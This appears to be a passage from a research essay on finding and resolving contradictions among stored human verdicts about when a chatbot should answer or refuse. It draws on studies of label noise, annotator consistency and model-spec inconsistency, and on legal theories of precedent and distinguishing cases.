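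If a detector did equally well on a repository of 10,000 cases, it would flag about 630 cases, about 330 of which would involve real contradictions. Hired annotators needed an average of 6.5 minutes per Wikipedia fact. At that rate, reviewing the flagged cases would take about 70 hours, compared with about 950 hours for 8,775 flagged pairs. But more than half of the inconsistencies in Semnani and colleagues' larger dataset were numerical, such as two different birth years for the same person. It is usually harder to establish whether two verdicts are compatible.

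CLAIRE also did much worse on harder material. The researchers used a simple detector to discard facts that nothing seemed to contradict, then had people label 955 of the rest. On the test half of this set, CLAIRE gave a randomly chosen inconsistent fact a higher score than a randomly chosen consistent one 75.1% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Simpler systems that retrieved once and then compared reached 72–73%. All of these systems used GPT-4o, a 2024 model, so newer models might do better.

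The systems raised false alarms when they confused people with the same name, treated rounded figures as conflicting, or compared facts from different periods. They also sometimes flagged differences of belief as contradictions, such as "Alice believes Earth is flat" and "Bob believes Earth is round". A case repository would raise similar false alarms. An asker with "about a week" until a deadline and one with six days may be in the same position, and two old verdicts may reflect a law that has since changed.

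Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning*, studied the material closest to this topic, OpenAI's Model Spec, a public description of how the company's models should behave. They split it into 405 rules and grouped related rules of equal authority into 32 sets. Simply asking Claude Opus 5 to find inconsistencies in each set produced 221 reports in total, of which two human reviewers accepted three, a precision of 1.4%. In most of the others, the document already resolved the apparent conflict, for example with an explicit exception or a worked example, or one response could satisfy both rules.

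The researchers then required the model to support each report by describing a concrete situation in which both rules apply, explaining why no response could satisfy both, and showing that nothing else in the document settles the matter. With this requirement, the model reported 13 inconsistencies, and the reviewers accepted five, a precision of 38.5%. In one accepted report, a developer wants only a translation of "Canberra is the capital of New Zealand", and a program will process the output. One rule requires the model to give the translation without comment, but another requires it to point out false premises. OpenAI's developers responded positively to all five reports and began internal discussions.

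At least one of the five is doubtful, though. A user describes putting her child at risk and asks the model to tell her she isn't a bad mother. According to Xie and colleagues, one rule permits polite reassurance and another forbids it as flattery. But a model that withholds the reassurance breaks neither rule, because the first doesn't require it. Without this case, precision would be 31%. Nobody has a complete list of the inconsistencies, so it is unknown how many the method missed.

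Requiring an argument for each report would also work well for cases. Before flagging two precedents as contradictory, the model would have to describe a new request that both govern, as Case X does for Cases A and B, and explain why no recorded difference distinguishes the two precedents. Reviewers could then check a specific claim instead of a general impression of conflict.

Using several detectors can catch more contradictions. In *LegalWiz* (2025), three detectors flagged only partly overlapping sets of possible contradictions in legal documents, so the researchers pooled the results for human labelling. Pooling also combines the detectors' false alarms, so it suits a repository with plenty of reviewers.

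### Extracting factors and then running the formal test

A language model could instead read each of the 10,000 cases once and mark which factors are present, leaving the comparison to the formal test. Retrieval would then be unnecessary, because a program can compare the factor lists of all opposite-verdict pairs, at most 25 million, in a few minutes.

Someone still has to supply the list of factors. In *Using LLMs to Discover Legal Factors*, Gray, Savelka and colleagues (2024) had language models draw up such a list from court opinions with little human help. These factors predicted outcomes moderately well, but not as well as factors defined by experts.

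Even with a good list of factors, small reading errors add up. Suppose two cases have identical facts and opposite verdicts, and a model marks each factor correctly 95% of the time, with independent errors. The test misses this contradiction if an error on any factor makes the answered case look stronger for answering than the refused one. For each factor, that happens with probability 0.95 × 0.05, or 4.75%. With 10 factors, the test finds the contradiction with probability (1 − 0.0475)^10, or about 61%. With 28 factors, the probability drops to about 26%, and even 99% accuracy raises it only to 76%.

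These figures may be too pessimistic, because a model might make the same mistake in two near-copies, which would do less harm. The errors can also create false contradictions if the model overlooks the one factor that separates two cases. A sensible compromise would be to allow one or two mismatched factors in the test and have a language model read the full text of the resulting pairs. The factor lists would then replace the embeddings for retrieval.

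### Flagging verdicts that disagree with their neighbours

Another method takes less compute because no language model has to compare cases. It looks for odd verdicts instead of clashing pairs. The program finds the 15 nearest neighbours of each case, this time whatever their verdict. If a case has the verdict "answer" and 13 of its neighbours have "refuse", someone should look at it again.

This belongs to an older line of work on finding wrong labels in training data. *Confident Learning* (Northcutt et al., 2019) describes a method that trains a model on part of the data, estimates how probable each label is for the rest, and flags the improbable ones. The method assumes that the chance of a wrong label depends only on the true category, not on the individual item. This is implausible for verdicts, because a judge is much more likely to make a mistake on a close call than on an obvious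 refusal.

In a recent check on simpler material, the method missed most errors. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) reports that human reviewers checked 40,000 scanned pages and judged 11.8% of the category labels wrong or unsure. With default settings, confident learning found less than a quarter of these labels. The simplest rule, flagging every page whose label differed from the model's prediction, found 23.5–38.4% of them, depending on the model, and 38.3–53.3% of its flags were correct.

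In a case repository, the neighbours may have the wrong verdict. In the earlier example, where a panel's verdict was "answer" and one worker's four verdicts were "refuse", this method would flag the panel's verdict. It also can't detect a nearly even split, such as eight neighbours marked "answer" and seven marked "refuse", although such a group may contain many contradictions.

*Humans Hallucinate Too* (2025) uses a language model's own reading instead of the neighbours, on subjective tasks that include recognising morality in text. The model is given an item and its label among its examples, then predicts the label for that item. If the prediction differs even though the original label is in its prompt, the researchers treat the label as suspect and replace it with the model's answer. A case repository should flag suspect labels this way but not replace them automatically, because that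 would let the model overrule the people whose judgment is supposed to guide it.

### Disagreement among models

Another way to look for contradictions is to give several models the same request. If the guidance is clear, the models should respond in similar ways, so wide disagreement may mean the guidance has a conflict or a gap.

Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, a study by researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere, tried this on a large scale. They generated more than 300,000 requests that force a choice between two values, such as doing the task as asked and giving sound business advice. Twelve models responded to each. For each of the two values, a model then scored every response from 0 (strongly opposes it) to 6 (strongly favours it). The disagreement on a request is the larger of the two standard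 deviations,

D = max(SD of the scores for value 1, SD of the scores for value 2),

and the researchers counted 1.5 or more as high.

They then asked three evaluator models whether responses from five OpenAI models complied with OpenAI's Model Spec. By majority vote, the evaluators judged all five responses noncompliant for 9.7% of the requests on which the five models disagreed most, against 0.7% of those on which they disagreed least. Disagreement therefore makes problems easier to find. But the evaluators agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.42, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), and the researchers confirmed contradictions only in selected examples, so the 9.7% is not comparable with the precision figures above.

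Models can also agree where the guidance conflicts. All five OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. Zhang and colleagues see a conflict in the spec between factual accuracy and presenting any point of view. A search for disagreement between models would have missed it. Xie and colleagues add that models may differ because of their training or ability, even when the document is consistent.

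Disagreement between models is a more useful signal when each model has to cite its grounds. Berlin and Swanda (2026), in *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, gave models from three companies the same long definitions of harassment, hate speech and non-violent crime. Three leading models still disagreed 191 times on real conversations. In a random sample of these disagreements, most were ambiguous cases in which each model had cited a different provision of the same document. A human adjudicator could decide them only by bringing in a prior view of how suspicious to be of the user. Berlin and Swanda warn that not every disagreement points to a real gap.

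A case repository could do the same with precedents, though nobody appears to have tested this. Several models would decide each request with access to the repository, and each would name the stored case it followed. If two models followed different cases and reached opposite verdicts, those cases would be a candidate contradiction, and the request would be a concrete example of the conflict. This method could find the pair even if the two cases shared little wording, as long as the search returned both.

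Each of these methods ends with human reviewers, who may also disagree. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), people chose the better of two models' moderation decisions, but their agreement was low (kappa = 0.27). Experienced moderators often disagree too. In *The Gray Area*, Alipour, Phadke and colleagues (2026) examined 4.3 million entries in Reddit's moderation logs and found that moderators disputed one case in seven. At least two people should therefore review each flagged pair separately, and the repository should keep every reviewer's opinion, even when they differ.

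## Telling noise, missing facts and lasting disagreement apart

Reviewers who have confirmed that Cases A and B contradict each other still don't know why. The judge who refused in Case B may have been tired, and might answer if someone asked her again. She may have noticed something in the asker's message that nobody recorded as a factor. Or she may think a chatbot should stay out of legal questions this close to a deadline, while the judge in Case A thinks the opposite.

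The right way to resolve a contradiction depends on its cause. If one judge made a mistake because she was tired, the repository's maintainers should correct her verdict. If the case is missing a fact, they should add it. If the two judges really disagree, there is no mistake to correct, and someone has to choose one view or keep both.

Nobody seems to have tested a way of finding the cause in a case repository. But researchers who study surveys and data labelling have tried most of the parts of one, and their work suggests four steps:

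| Step | Informative result | What it suggests | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the same judges again after a delay | Many change their verdicts | Noise | Whether they slipped or reconsidered |
| Show each judge both cases side by side | She gives both the same verdict | She sees no relevant difference | Which of the stored verdicts was the mistake |
| Ask what further fact would change her verdict | She names a fact the entry leaves out | A missing fact | Whether that fact influenced her the first time |
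| Compare groups of judges | The groups lean in opposite directions | Lasting disagreement | Which group is right |

Repeating the question should come first, before the judge sees the two cases together. Once she knows that they clash, she may choose her later verdicts to look consistent.

### Asking the same judges again

Suppose 20 judges decide Case X and split 10 to 10. Two weeks later they decide it again, and the split is still 10 to 10. These totals could hide very different behaviour:

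| | Answer both times | Refuse both times | Answer, then refuse | Refuse, then answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two judges change | 9 | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| Ten judges change | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

If two of the 20 judges changed their verdicts, the split is mostly stable disagreement. If ten changed, the verdicts look like coin tosses, because about half the judges would also change if they tossed a coin each time. Twenty judges are enough to tell these two cases apart, since coin tossing would produce two or fewer changes only about once in 5,000 attempts. Six changes would be harder to interpret, because the true rate of change could be anywhere from about 15% to 52%.

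A simple formula covers the cases in between. Let p be the probability that a particular judge chooses "answer", and suppose her verdicts on different occasions are independent. Two of her verdicts then differ with probability 2p(1 − p). Averaging this over all judges gives the rate at which judges disagree with themselves, D_self. If D_between is the rate at which two different judges disagree, then

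D_between = D_self + 2 Var(p),

where Var(p) is the variance of p across judges. If all judges had the same p, the variance would be zero and they would disagree with each other exactly as often as with themselves. The ratio D_self ÷ D_between is therefore the share of disagreement that comes from individual judges being unsteady. In the example, two different judges disagree about half the time, so the share is about 20% if two judges changed and 100% if ten did.

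*On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) reports a real counterpart to this example, in which people chose which of two fictional patients should receive the only available kidney. The larger study analysed responses from 52 participants, who took part in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Each session had 60 comparisons, including six that appeared twice in every session, with the patients and their features in a different order.

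On the three easy comparisons, participants almost all agreed with each other and made their own usual choice at least 99% of the time. On the most evenly divided one, choices split 53 to 47, and participants made their own usual choice 86.4% of the time on average. This measure can't fall below 50%, so 86.4% is less consistent than it sounds. Combining the average with the spread between participants (a standard deviation of 14.4 points) implies that two choices by the same person would differ about 20% of the time. Choices by two different people would differ about 50% of the time, so roughly 40% of the disagreement between people could be noise.

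If a repository contained two near-copies of a case this hard, a single judge would contradict herself on them about one time in five, and two judges who judged one copy each would contradict each other about half the time.

Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023), in *Consistency is Key*, found a larger share of noise in labelling tasks. Sixteen crowd workers labelled 50 items from each of four datasets, then labelled them again two weeks later. One task was to mark messages as offensive or not. The researchers had picked items on which earlier annotators disagreed. Workers repeated their own label 74.2% of the time, and two different workers agreed 66.7% of the time. By the formula, which also works for three labels, workers' own inconsistency could account for about 77% of the disagreement between them.

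Researchers rarely check whether annotators agree with themselves when they label the same item again. Abercrombie and colleagues searched more than 80,000 publications on language processing and found only 56 that reported how often they did. In *Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanation* (2023), annotators could choose several labels for an item but chose just one in 83% of responses. The paper concludes that much of the variation lies between people rather than within undecided individuals. But people can be sure of one label today and equally sure of another in two weeks, so a firm-looking answer can be misleading unless the question is repeated.

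A program could estimate how steady a judge is from her verdicts on different cases, without repeats, but the modelling can add inconsistency of its own. Boerstler and colleagues tried something similar by training a separate model on each session. Models of the same participant agreed on 79.6% of all possible comparisons. Models trained on the choices of a simulated judge who always followed one fixed rule agreed on only 88.6%, so the modelling could account for more than half of the apparent inconsistency. Direct repeats take more work but avoid this problem.

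If the delay is too short, judges may remember their earlier answers and so look more consistent than they are. Abercrombie and colleagues found two papers that had varied the delay, and in both, annotators became less consistent as it grew.

### Differences that a repeat doesn't reveal

Asking again detects only one kind of noise. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, treat a label as a measurement and divide its error into three parts:

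error = β_j + ρ_i + σ_ijt

Here β_j is the difficulty of item j, ρ_i is the steady tendency of annotator i, and σ_ijt is whatever affected that annotator on occasion t, such as tiredness or a noisy room. They illustrate each part with a factual claim. Two annotators may both struggle with an ambiguous claim that coffee cures depression. One who lacks medical knowledge may be wrong about vitamin D every time. A distracted annotator may mislabel the claim that Venus is closer to the Sun than Earth is, despite knowing that it is true.

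Asking someone to judge the same case again can reveal that they were distracted the first time, but not that they consistently rate high or low. Suppose one crowd worker rates every response half a point lower than another does. With a threshold of 3.5, a response counts as appropriate if the lenient worker rates it 3.8, but not if the strict worker rates it 3.3. Both would give the same ratings two weeks later, so the repeat would suggest lasting disagreement. Yet they may agree completely on which cases are worse than others and differ only in how they use the scale. The repository's managers can check this by giving both workers the same batch of cases and comparing their average ratings.

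Whether an annotator's steady tendency counts as error depends on the question. If each item has one true label, as a claim about vitamin D does, an annotator who always departs from it is always wrong. Chew and colleagues also allow for tasks in which the true label differs between people. In such tasks, a judge who is consistently strict about legal advice may be reporting her values accurately. Chew and colleagues offer a statistical check of which assumption fits a set of labels better, but a good fit can't establish that a moral question has no right answer.

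Abercrombie and colleagues tried to use repeated judgments to separate two causes of disagreement. They expected a judge's answers to stay the same on subjective items, where people hold different views, and to vary on ambiguous ones. Two researchers classified the items as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward. These classifications didn't predict the agreement rates (p = 0.26), and the researchers barely agreed on some tasks, with kappas from 0.02 to 0.47. The study was small, but it is a reason not to infer the cause of a disagreement directly from the two agreement rates.

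### Has the judge changed her mind?

Treating a changed verdict as noise may be unfair to the judge. She might have thought about the case for two weeks and reached a better view, in which case her second verdict should replace the first.

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, looked for this in a larger study of kidney choices, analysing responses from 404 people who completed three to five sessions over up to two weeks. On average, participants changed their response to a repeated comparison 6–20% of the time, and more often when the comparison involved more trade-offs. The researchers also estimated how much weight each participant gave to features such as years on the waiting list, and found that some relied on fewer features as the sessions went on. These participants may have been getting tired and taking shortcuts, or worked out what mattered to them.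 Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone can't show which explanation is right, and that researchers need to collect people's reasons as well.

Experience with the task can also change people's answers. *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026) compares annotators' labels for the same texts before and after a period of annotation work, to look for growing competence. If a repository's judges improve with experience, their early verdicts deserve less trust than their later ones.

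One way to check is to ask the judge a third time. A judge who changed her mind for a reason should repeat her new verdict, while one who slipped will usually go back to her old one. An undecided judge will repeat her new verdict half the time, so a single repeat is weak evidence that she had a reason, and it helps to ask her what changed. If a new law or a good argument had persuaded the judges in the earlier example, most of the ten who changed would also have moved the same way, instead of five each way.

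When a judge's verdict changes within a few weeks and the judge can't explain why, noise seems the safer assumption. *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time* (Rehren, 2020) compared judgments about sacrificial dilemmas, in which someone must be harmed to save others, with answers to two general questionnaires about morality. All three were about equally stable, and reasons didn't easily explain the changes. Over several years the assumption would be weaker, because laws, public attitudes and knowledge of AI systems change. None of these kidney studies lasted longer than about two weeks.

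Noise can also come from people who answer carefully. On the evenly divided comparison, participants in Boerstler and colleagues' study took an average of 13.7 seconds when they departed from their usual choice and 9.1 seconds when they kept to it. They were also less consistent when the weights they gave to the patients' features produced similar scores for the two patients. Removing hasty workers would therefore leave much of this inconsistency.

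Some participants may have been indifferent. Someone who thinks both patients have an equal claim can choose a different one each time without changing her view. A repository could let judges say that either response is acceptable. Otherwise such a judge will have to choose one, and her choices may later look contradictory.

### Asking for reasons and missing facts

If few judges change their verdicts, the next step is to show each of them both cases. When different people judged the two cases, the stored verdicts don't show whether any one person would treat the cases differently. In *Moral framing effects within subjects*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong similarly argue that studies that show each wording to different people can't accurately estimate how much wording affects moral judgments. They therefore tested both wordings on the same people.

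A judge who sees Cases A and B together may say "answer" to both. Her verdicts then satisfy the a fortiori constraint, and the stored contradiction came either from a slip or from a difference between judges. If she still wants to answer A and refuse B, she should say how they differ. She might point to a fact that the entry for B omits, such as, in the earlier example, the asker's plan to hide money from a court.

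Often the message leaves out a relevant fact and each judge fills the gap with her own assumption, so it helps to ask what further fact would change a verdict. Suppose the judge in Case B says she would answer if she knew that the asker wasn't hiding money. The repository's managers can write two versions of B, one stating that the asker is hiding money and one stating that the asker isn't, and give both to the judges who disagreed. If everyone answers one version and refuses the other, the missing fact probably caused the split. If the judges still divide on both versions, they disagree about something else. Testing the fact is better than taking the judge's word for it, because people can invent a plausible reason after the event.

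To separate mistakes from legitimate variation, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *VariErr NLI*, had annotators explain their labels and later review the explanations. Four annotators each read 500 pairs of short texts and decided whether the first text showed that the second was true, showed that it was false, or left it open. They could give more than one label and wrote a sentence explaining each. At least a month later, the same four people judged whether each of the 1,933 explanations, including their own, made sense for its label, without seeing who had written it.

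Annotators accepted 88.6% of their own explained labels when they reviewed them. The researchers counted a label as an error only if everyone who had given it rejected their own reasons for it. Removing rejected labels raised agreement between annotators from 0.35 to 0.50 on a kappa-like scale and reduced the average number of different labels per item from about 1.8 to 1.5. Some of the original disagreement was error, but much of it remained after annotators had corrected themselves.

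The researchers removed more when they instead kept only the labels that at least two of the other three annotators accepted, and agreement rose to 0.69. Doing this with moral verdicts would be risky, since it could delete a minority's considered view along with the mistakes. An annotator's own review can also conflict with the other annotators' opinions. One text said that a newspaper's price for preprints "might be as low as 5 or 6 cents", and an annotator decided that this ruled out a price of $5. On review the annotator rejected that reasoning, but two of the other three accepted it.

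In the second round, annotators saw everyone's explanations next to their own, so those who rejected their own earlier labels may have been persuaded by someone else's argument. They were also judging what follows from a text, and people may be less willing to reject their own moral verdicts. Still, a repository could copy the design with little effort by showing judges their old verdicts and reasons, mixed with other people's and without names.

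Reasons can also reveal disagreement that matching verdicts hide. According to *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI* (2023), annotators gave the same label for different reasons in about 13% of a similar dataset. Two judges might both refuse Case B, one because of the deadline and the other because she suspects fraud. They would disagree on a case with a close deadline and no sign of fraud.

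It is best to ask a judge for her reasons when she gives her verdict, because a reviewer who guesses why two judges disagreed could easily be wrong. The same paper compared the causes of variation in annotators' own explanations with the causes linguists had assigned to the items, and agreement was only 0.30.

### Comparing groups of judges

Lasting disagreement sometimes occurs between groups. For example, Cheong and colleagues found that legal experts who used AI more were more open to detailed responses. If frequent AI users mostly answer Case X and the others mostly refuse, and both groups do so again two weeks later, random slips are unlikely to explain the difference.

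A difference on one case can still be chance. Suppose ten lawyers and ten other people split 10 to 10 overall, with seven lawyers voting to refuse and seven of the others voting to answer. Dividing the same judges into two groups at random would produce a gap at least that large about 18% of the time. If eight lawyers voted to refuse and eight of the others voted to answer, the figure would be about 2%. But if reviewers compared five pairs of groups on each of 100 such cases, they should expect about a dozen gaps that large by chance. They can guard against this by choosing the comparison in advance or checking an apparent pattern on new cases with new judges.

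Finding no gap doesn't show that a disagreement is noise. *Who and What?* (2026) concludes that much of the variation between annotators may come from how individuals react to particular items, and less from annotators' characteristics or from the items alone. A judge might be lenient in general but very strict about court deadlines because she once missed one. This would show up in her repeated verdicts on several deadline cases, but not in her age or profession.

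A steady gap between groups may come from a missing fact rather than different values. The lawyers may say the chatbot should refuse because they know how hard it is to undo a missed deadline, while the others may say it should answer because they don't know this. The managers can tell everyone the fact and ask again. If the gap stays, the judges probably disagree about how much risk a chatbot should take with someone else's court case.

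## Distinguishing: removing a contradiction by naming a relevant difference

When a fact missing from the record gives a good reason to treat two clashing cases differently, the repository's maintainers can add it and keep both verdicts. Distinguishing cases takes less authority than overruling them. When the House of Lords was England's highest court, the Court of Appeal could not overrule its decisions but could distinguish them. A repository might similarly let a crowd worker distinguish an expert panel's verdict even if she can't overrule it, so its maintainers need a way to tell good distinctions from bad ones.

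### Narrowing a rule or weighing reasons

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz, among others, thinks a precedent lays down a rule. In the earlier trust example, the rule is that recipients must return such gifts. A court that lets the borrower keep hers narrows the rule by adding an exception for people who have borrowed against their gifts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two formal limits on such narrowing. The later ruling must keep every condition of the earlier one, and it must still support the earlier result on the earlier facts.

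These limits don't rule out much. If the first gift was a painting and the second is a house, a court could restrict the old rule to paintings and stay within both limits.

Grant Lamond, who wrote the encyclopedia's entry, sees a precedent as a decision about the balance of reasons in one case, which later courts must treat as correct. They can depart from it only if the new case differs in a way that supports a different result, and only if relying on the difference doesn't imply that the earlier court was wrong. The switch from a painting to a house fails this test unless something about houses strengthens the recipient's claim. A court also can't rely on a fact that was present in the earlier case, even if the earlier ruling didn't depend on it, because the earlier court knew that fact when it reached its result. A repository that stores only the facts each verdict depended on can't enforce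 this restriction.

McBride (2018), in *No Reasons*, argues that the core of Lamond's account gives the same results as Raz's. If that is right, a repository's designers don't have to choose between the two accounts. But Lamond's test requires people to judge whether one set of facts makes a better case than another, and some legal theorists doubt that this is generally possible.

### Case B with a custody dispute

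Suppose a reviewer rereads the message in Case B and finds that the court will decide who gets custody of the asker's child. She adds r2, a factor for refusing, because a bad answer could harm the child as well as the asker.

| Case | Factors | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A | a1, r1 | answer |
| B | a1, a2, a3, r1, r2 | refuse |
| X | a1, a2, r1 | not yet decided |

B still has a1, A's only answer-factor, but it now also has r2, a refuse-factor that A lacks, so the two verdicts no longer contradict each other under the result model.

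To decide Case X, the reviewer can use a test from Prakken, in *A Formal Analysis of some Factor- and Precedent-based Accounts of Precedential Constraint*. It lists the relevant differences between a precedent C and a new case X. Let F be the factors in a case that favour the precedent's verdict, and G the factors that oppose it. The relevant differences are

D(C, X) = (F(C) \ F(X)) ∪ (G(X) \ G(C)),

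where \ means "leaving out those in" and ∪ joins the two lists. In words, they are the supporting factors that the new case lacks and the opposing factors that it adds. If the list is empty for some precedent, the new case must get that precedent's verdict. Prakken proves that, in the result model, the test works even if the repository contains contradictions.

The list for Case A is empty, because X has a1 and X's only refuse-factor, r1, is also in A. The list for Case B used to be empty too, so the chatbot had to both answer and refuse X. Now it contains r2, because custody supported the refusal in B and X doesn't involve custody. Only A governs X, so the chatbot must answer.

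This assumes that neither A nor X involves custody. If nobody recorded this for Case A, r2 is unknown there. Under van Woerkom's rule for incomplete entries, A would then still require an answer in Case B, because A's judge decided to answer without knowing whether it involved custody. The contradiction would remain, so the reviewer has to reread A as well. If the asker in X hasn't said whether the case is about a child, the chatbot should ask her before relying on A.

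The repair also leaves the repository with less guidance. Before the correction, A and B together governed 12 of the 16 possible combinations of the four original factors, although they required opposite verdicts on four. When custody is absent, A now governs eight of those 16 combinations and B governs none. For example, no precedent now covers an asker who cannot afford a lawyer and faces a close deadline but doesn't name the jurisdiction, whereas before the correction she had to be refused.

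### Adding a fact and narrowing a reason

If the repository also binds later decisions to earlier reasons, adding a fact may not be enough to remove a contradiction. Suppose the judge in Case B gave the close deadline, r1, as her reason. Case A contains r1, and B contains A's reason, a1, so the two cases clash under the reason model. Adding the fact that custody is at stake in B doesn't change this. The reviewer must also narrow B's reason from r1 to r1 and r2 together, which A doesn't contain.

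These two changes need different evidence. The asker's message shows whether custody was at stake, but the reviewer has to ask the judge whether it was part of her reason. A reviewer who narrows the reason without asking is substituting her own judgment for the judge's.

Making custody the whole reason in Case B can create a new contradiction. Suppose the asker in Case E names the jurisdiction and is in a custody dispute with no close deadline, and the judge answers because of a1. If B's reason is r1, the two cases are compatible, because E has no close deadline. If B's reason becomes r2 alone, they contradict each other, because E contains r2 and B contains a1. If the reason is r1 and r2 together, they stay compatible. Adding to a reason can't create a contradiction, because fewer cases contain all of a longer reason. This is a practical argument for the rule that a narrower ruling must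 keep the old conditions.

Someone should also check every other stored case for the new factor, because recording it elsewhere can bring back an apparently resolved contradiction. Suppose Case F has a1, a2 and r1, and its verdict is "answer". F contradicted B before the correction, and adding r2 to B appears to separate them. If F's message turns out to involve custody too, F also gains r2 and the contradiction returns, although custody still explains why B differs from A.

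Rereading a thousand messages for signs of a custody dispute takes much longer than comparing the entries, so a language model could read the messages first and leave the doubtful ones to people.

### How HYPO and CATO argued over differences

Researchers in AI and law began automating arguments about distinctions in the 1980s. Edwina Rissland and Kevin Ashley developed HYPO, which compared disputes over trade secrets. *Case-based reasoning and law* (Rissland, Ashley and Branting, 2006) describes HYPO as the first legal reasoning system to use actual precedents. It produced arguments in which one side cites a precedent, the other responds, and the first rebuts the response.

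HYPO could distinguish cases by differences of degree. A company's claim that someone stole its secret gets weaker as the company tells more outsiders. If a company that told two outsiders won its case, a defendant sued by a company that told 200 can distinguish that precedent.

CATO, a later system by Vincent Aleven and Ashley, used 26 yes-or-no factors, 13 for each side, and grouped them under more general reasons. Bench-Capon (2021), in *Using Issues to Explain Legal Decisions*, discusses an example with two precedents and a new case:

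| Case | Favours the plaintiff | Favours the defendant | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceived | Security measures; deception | Told outsiders; information available elsewhere | Plaintiff |
| NoMeasures | Bribery | Told outsiders; information available elsewhere | Defendant |
| Bribed | Security measures; bribery | Told outsiders; product can be reverse-engineered | Not yet decided |

The plaintiff in Bribed cites Deceived. The defendant replies that nobody deceived this plaintiff and that this product can be reverse-engineered. He can also cite NoMeasures as a counterexample.

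The plaintiff then argues that the differences don't matter. Bribery can take the place of deception because both are improper ways to get a secret. Reverse engineering is similar to finding the information elsewhere, which didn't stop the plaintiff in Deceived from winning. NoMeasures is different because the plaintiff there did nothing to protect the secret.

Substitution replaces one factor with a similar one. A plaintiff can also try cancellation, which offsets a factor with one that favours the other side. CATO allowed either move only if the two factors fell under a shared general reason, and the closer the connection, the more persuasive the move. Bench-Capon criticises a later method that lacks this restriction. That method lets the plaintiff argue that bribery cancels the possibility of reverse engineering, although the two have little to do with each other.

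Under Prakken's test, neither precedent settles Bribed, because each differs from it in two relevant ways. CATO laid out the arguments in Bribed and left the decision to the user.

Reviewers of a case repository could work the same way. When someone distinguishes Case B because of custody, the software could look for a factor that might cancel r2. One candidate is a3, since the asker is only asking about procedure, such as which form to file. A chatbot is less likely to do harm by explaining a form than by advising on who should get the child. The reviewer would then have to explain why custody still matters.

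There is some evidence that people can learn from arguments like these. Rissland and colleagues report a controlled experiment in which CATO taught students the basic skills of arguing from cases as well as an accomplished human instructor did. They also describe Truth-Teller, which compared pairs of dilemmas about telling the truth and produced explanations of how they were alike or different that were comparable to undergraduates'. These dilemmas are closer to the cases in an AI case repository than CATO's trade secret cases are. But a good explanation of how two dilemmas differ can miss the difference that led a judge to decide them differently.

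### Can every precedent be escaped?

The main objection to distinguishing is that any two cases differ somehow. Lord Leggatt, a judge on the UK Supreme Court, asks what following a past decision involves when the facts of every case are different. If any difference is enough to distinguish two cases, people who dislike a precedent can always avoid it, and the repository will look consistent because its verdicts no longer constrain anyone.

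Requiring a difference in factors doesn't remove the problem, because a precedent governs few of the possible cases. Real cases have only a few of CATO's 26 factors each, and there are 65,780 possible cases with exactly five. Under the result model, a precedent with three factors for the winner and two for the loser governs only 66 of these, about one in 1,000. If the judge had said that one of the three winning factors was enough, the precedent would govern 1,001, about one in 66. Recording reasons therefore makes precedents much harder to distinguish, but each one still leaves most combinations undecided.

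#### Accepting only recognised factors

One reply is to allow distinctions only on facts from an agreed list. Nobody could then distinguish a case because the asker's deadline is on a Friday. *Precedential Constraint* (Bench-Capon and Atkinson, 2021) explains that CATO's developers set a demanding standard for at least some factors. They counted a lack of security measures as a factor for the defendant because judges had explicitly said that it helped him. They found no judge who had said that a lack of disclosures helped the plaintiff, so they didn't make that a factor.

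This excludes frivolous distinctions, but the calculation above already assumed a list of 26 serious factors. A fixed list can also exclude good distinctions, such as custody, which wasn't on the list until a reviewer noticed it. CATO's list grew as its developers studied more cases. Fourteen of its factors correspond to aspects that HYPO covered, and the other twelve were new.

A repository could let reviewers propose new factors but require a second group, which doesn't know which contradiction prompted the proposal, to decide whether each factor matters and which verdict it favours. This would make it harder to invent a factor just to keep two contradictory verdicts.

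#### Comparing cases issue by issue

Bench-Capon and Atkinson argue that cases should be compared issue by issue instead of as wholes. To win a trade-secret case, a plaintiff must show that the information was valuable, that she kept it secret, and that the defendant misappropriated it. She can show misappropriation by proving that the defendant obtained the information by improper means or used it in breach of a confidential relationship. When cases are compared this way, a difference on one issue does not justify ignoring a precedent on another.

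A dispute over the recipe for a drink called Lynchburg Lemonade illustrates this. Tony Mason's recipe was unique but could be reverse-engineered, and an earlier case, K and G, had treated similar information as valuable. Mason had disclosed the recipe in negotiations, but the defendant knew it was confidential, and another case, National Instruments, had found a confidential relationship on those facts. Neither precedent governs if you compare whole cases, because the disclosure distinguishes Mason's case from K and G, and the possibility of reverse engineering distinguishes it from National Instruments. But if you compare issue by issue, each precedent settles one disputed issue, and together they require a win for Mason.

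The number of descriptions also drops sharply, to 320 across the five issues in their analysis, because each issue has only five to seven factors. Bench-Capon and Atkinson cite a test in which an issue-based program made a prediction in 99.5% of cases, against 73.1% for a system that compared whole cases. These figures include wrong predictions as well as right ones, so they don't show which program was right more often.

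This would be harder for an AI case repository. An authoritative legal text sets out the issues in trade-secret law, but no agreed equivalent exists for deciding when a chatbot should answer. An expert panel could propose two issues, such as whether the chatbot can answer reliably and whether the risk is acceptable. Custody would then bear only on risk, so nobody could use it to distinguish a precedent about reliability. But some judges might want a third issue, such as whether refusing would leave the asker with no help.

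People can also disagree about which issue a factor belongs to. To fit the court's reasoning in Mason's case, Bench-Capon counts security measures as evidence that information is valuable, as well as evidence that its owner kept it secret. An earlier scheme counted them only as evidence of secrecy. Under that scheme, the plaintiff in Bribed has no factor to set against the possibility of reverse engineering when the court considers value. Someone who wants to avoid following a precedent could therefore argue about which issue a factor belongs to.

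#### Holding people to their distinctions

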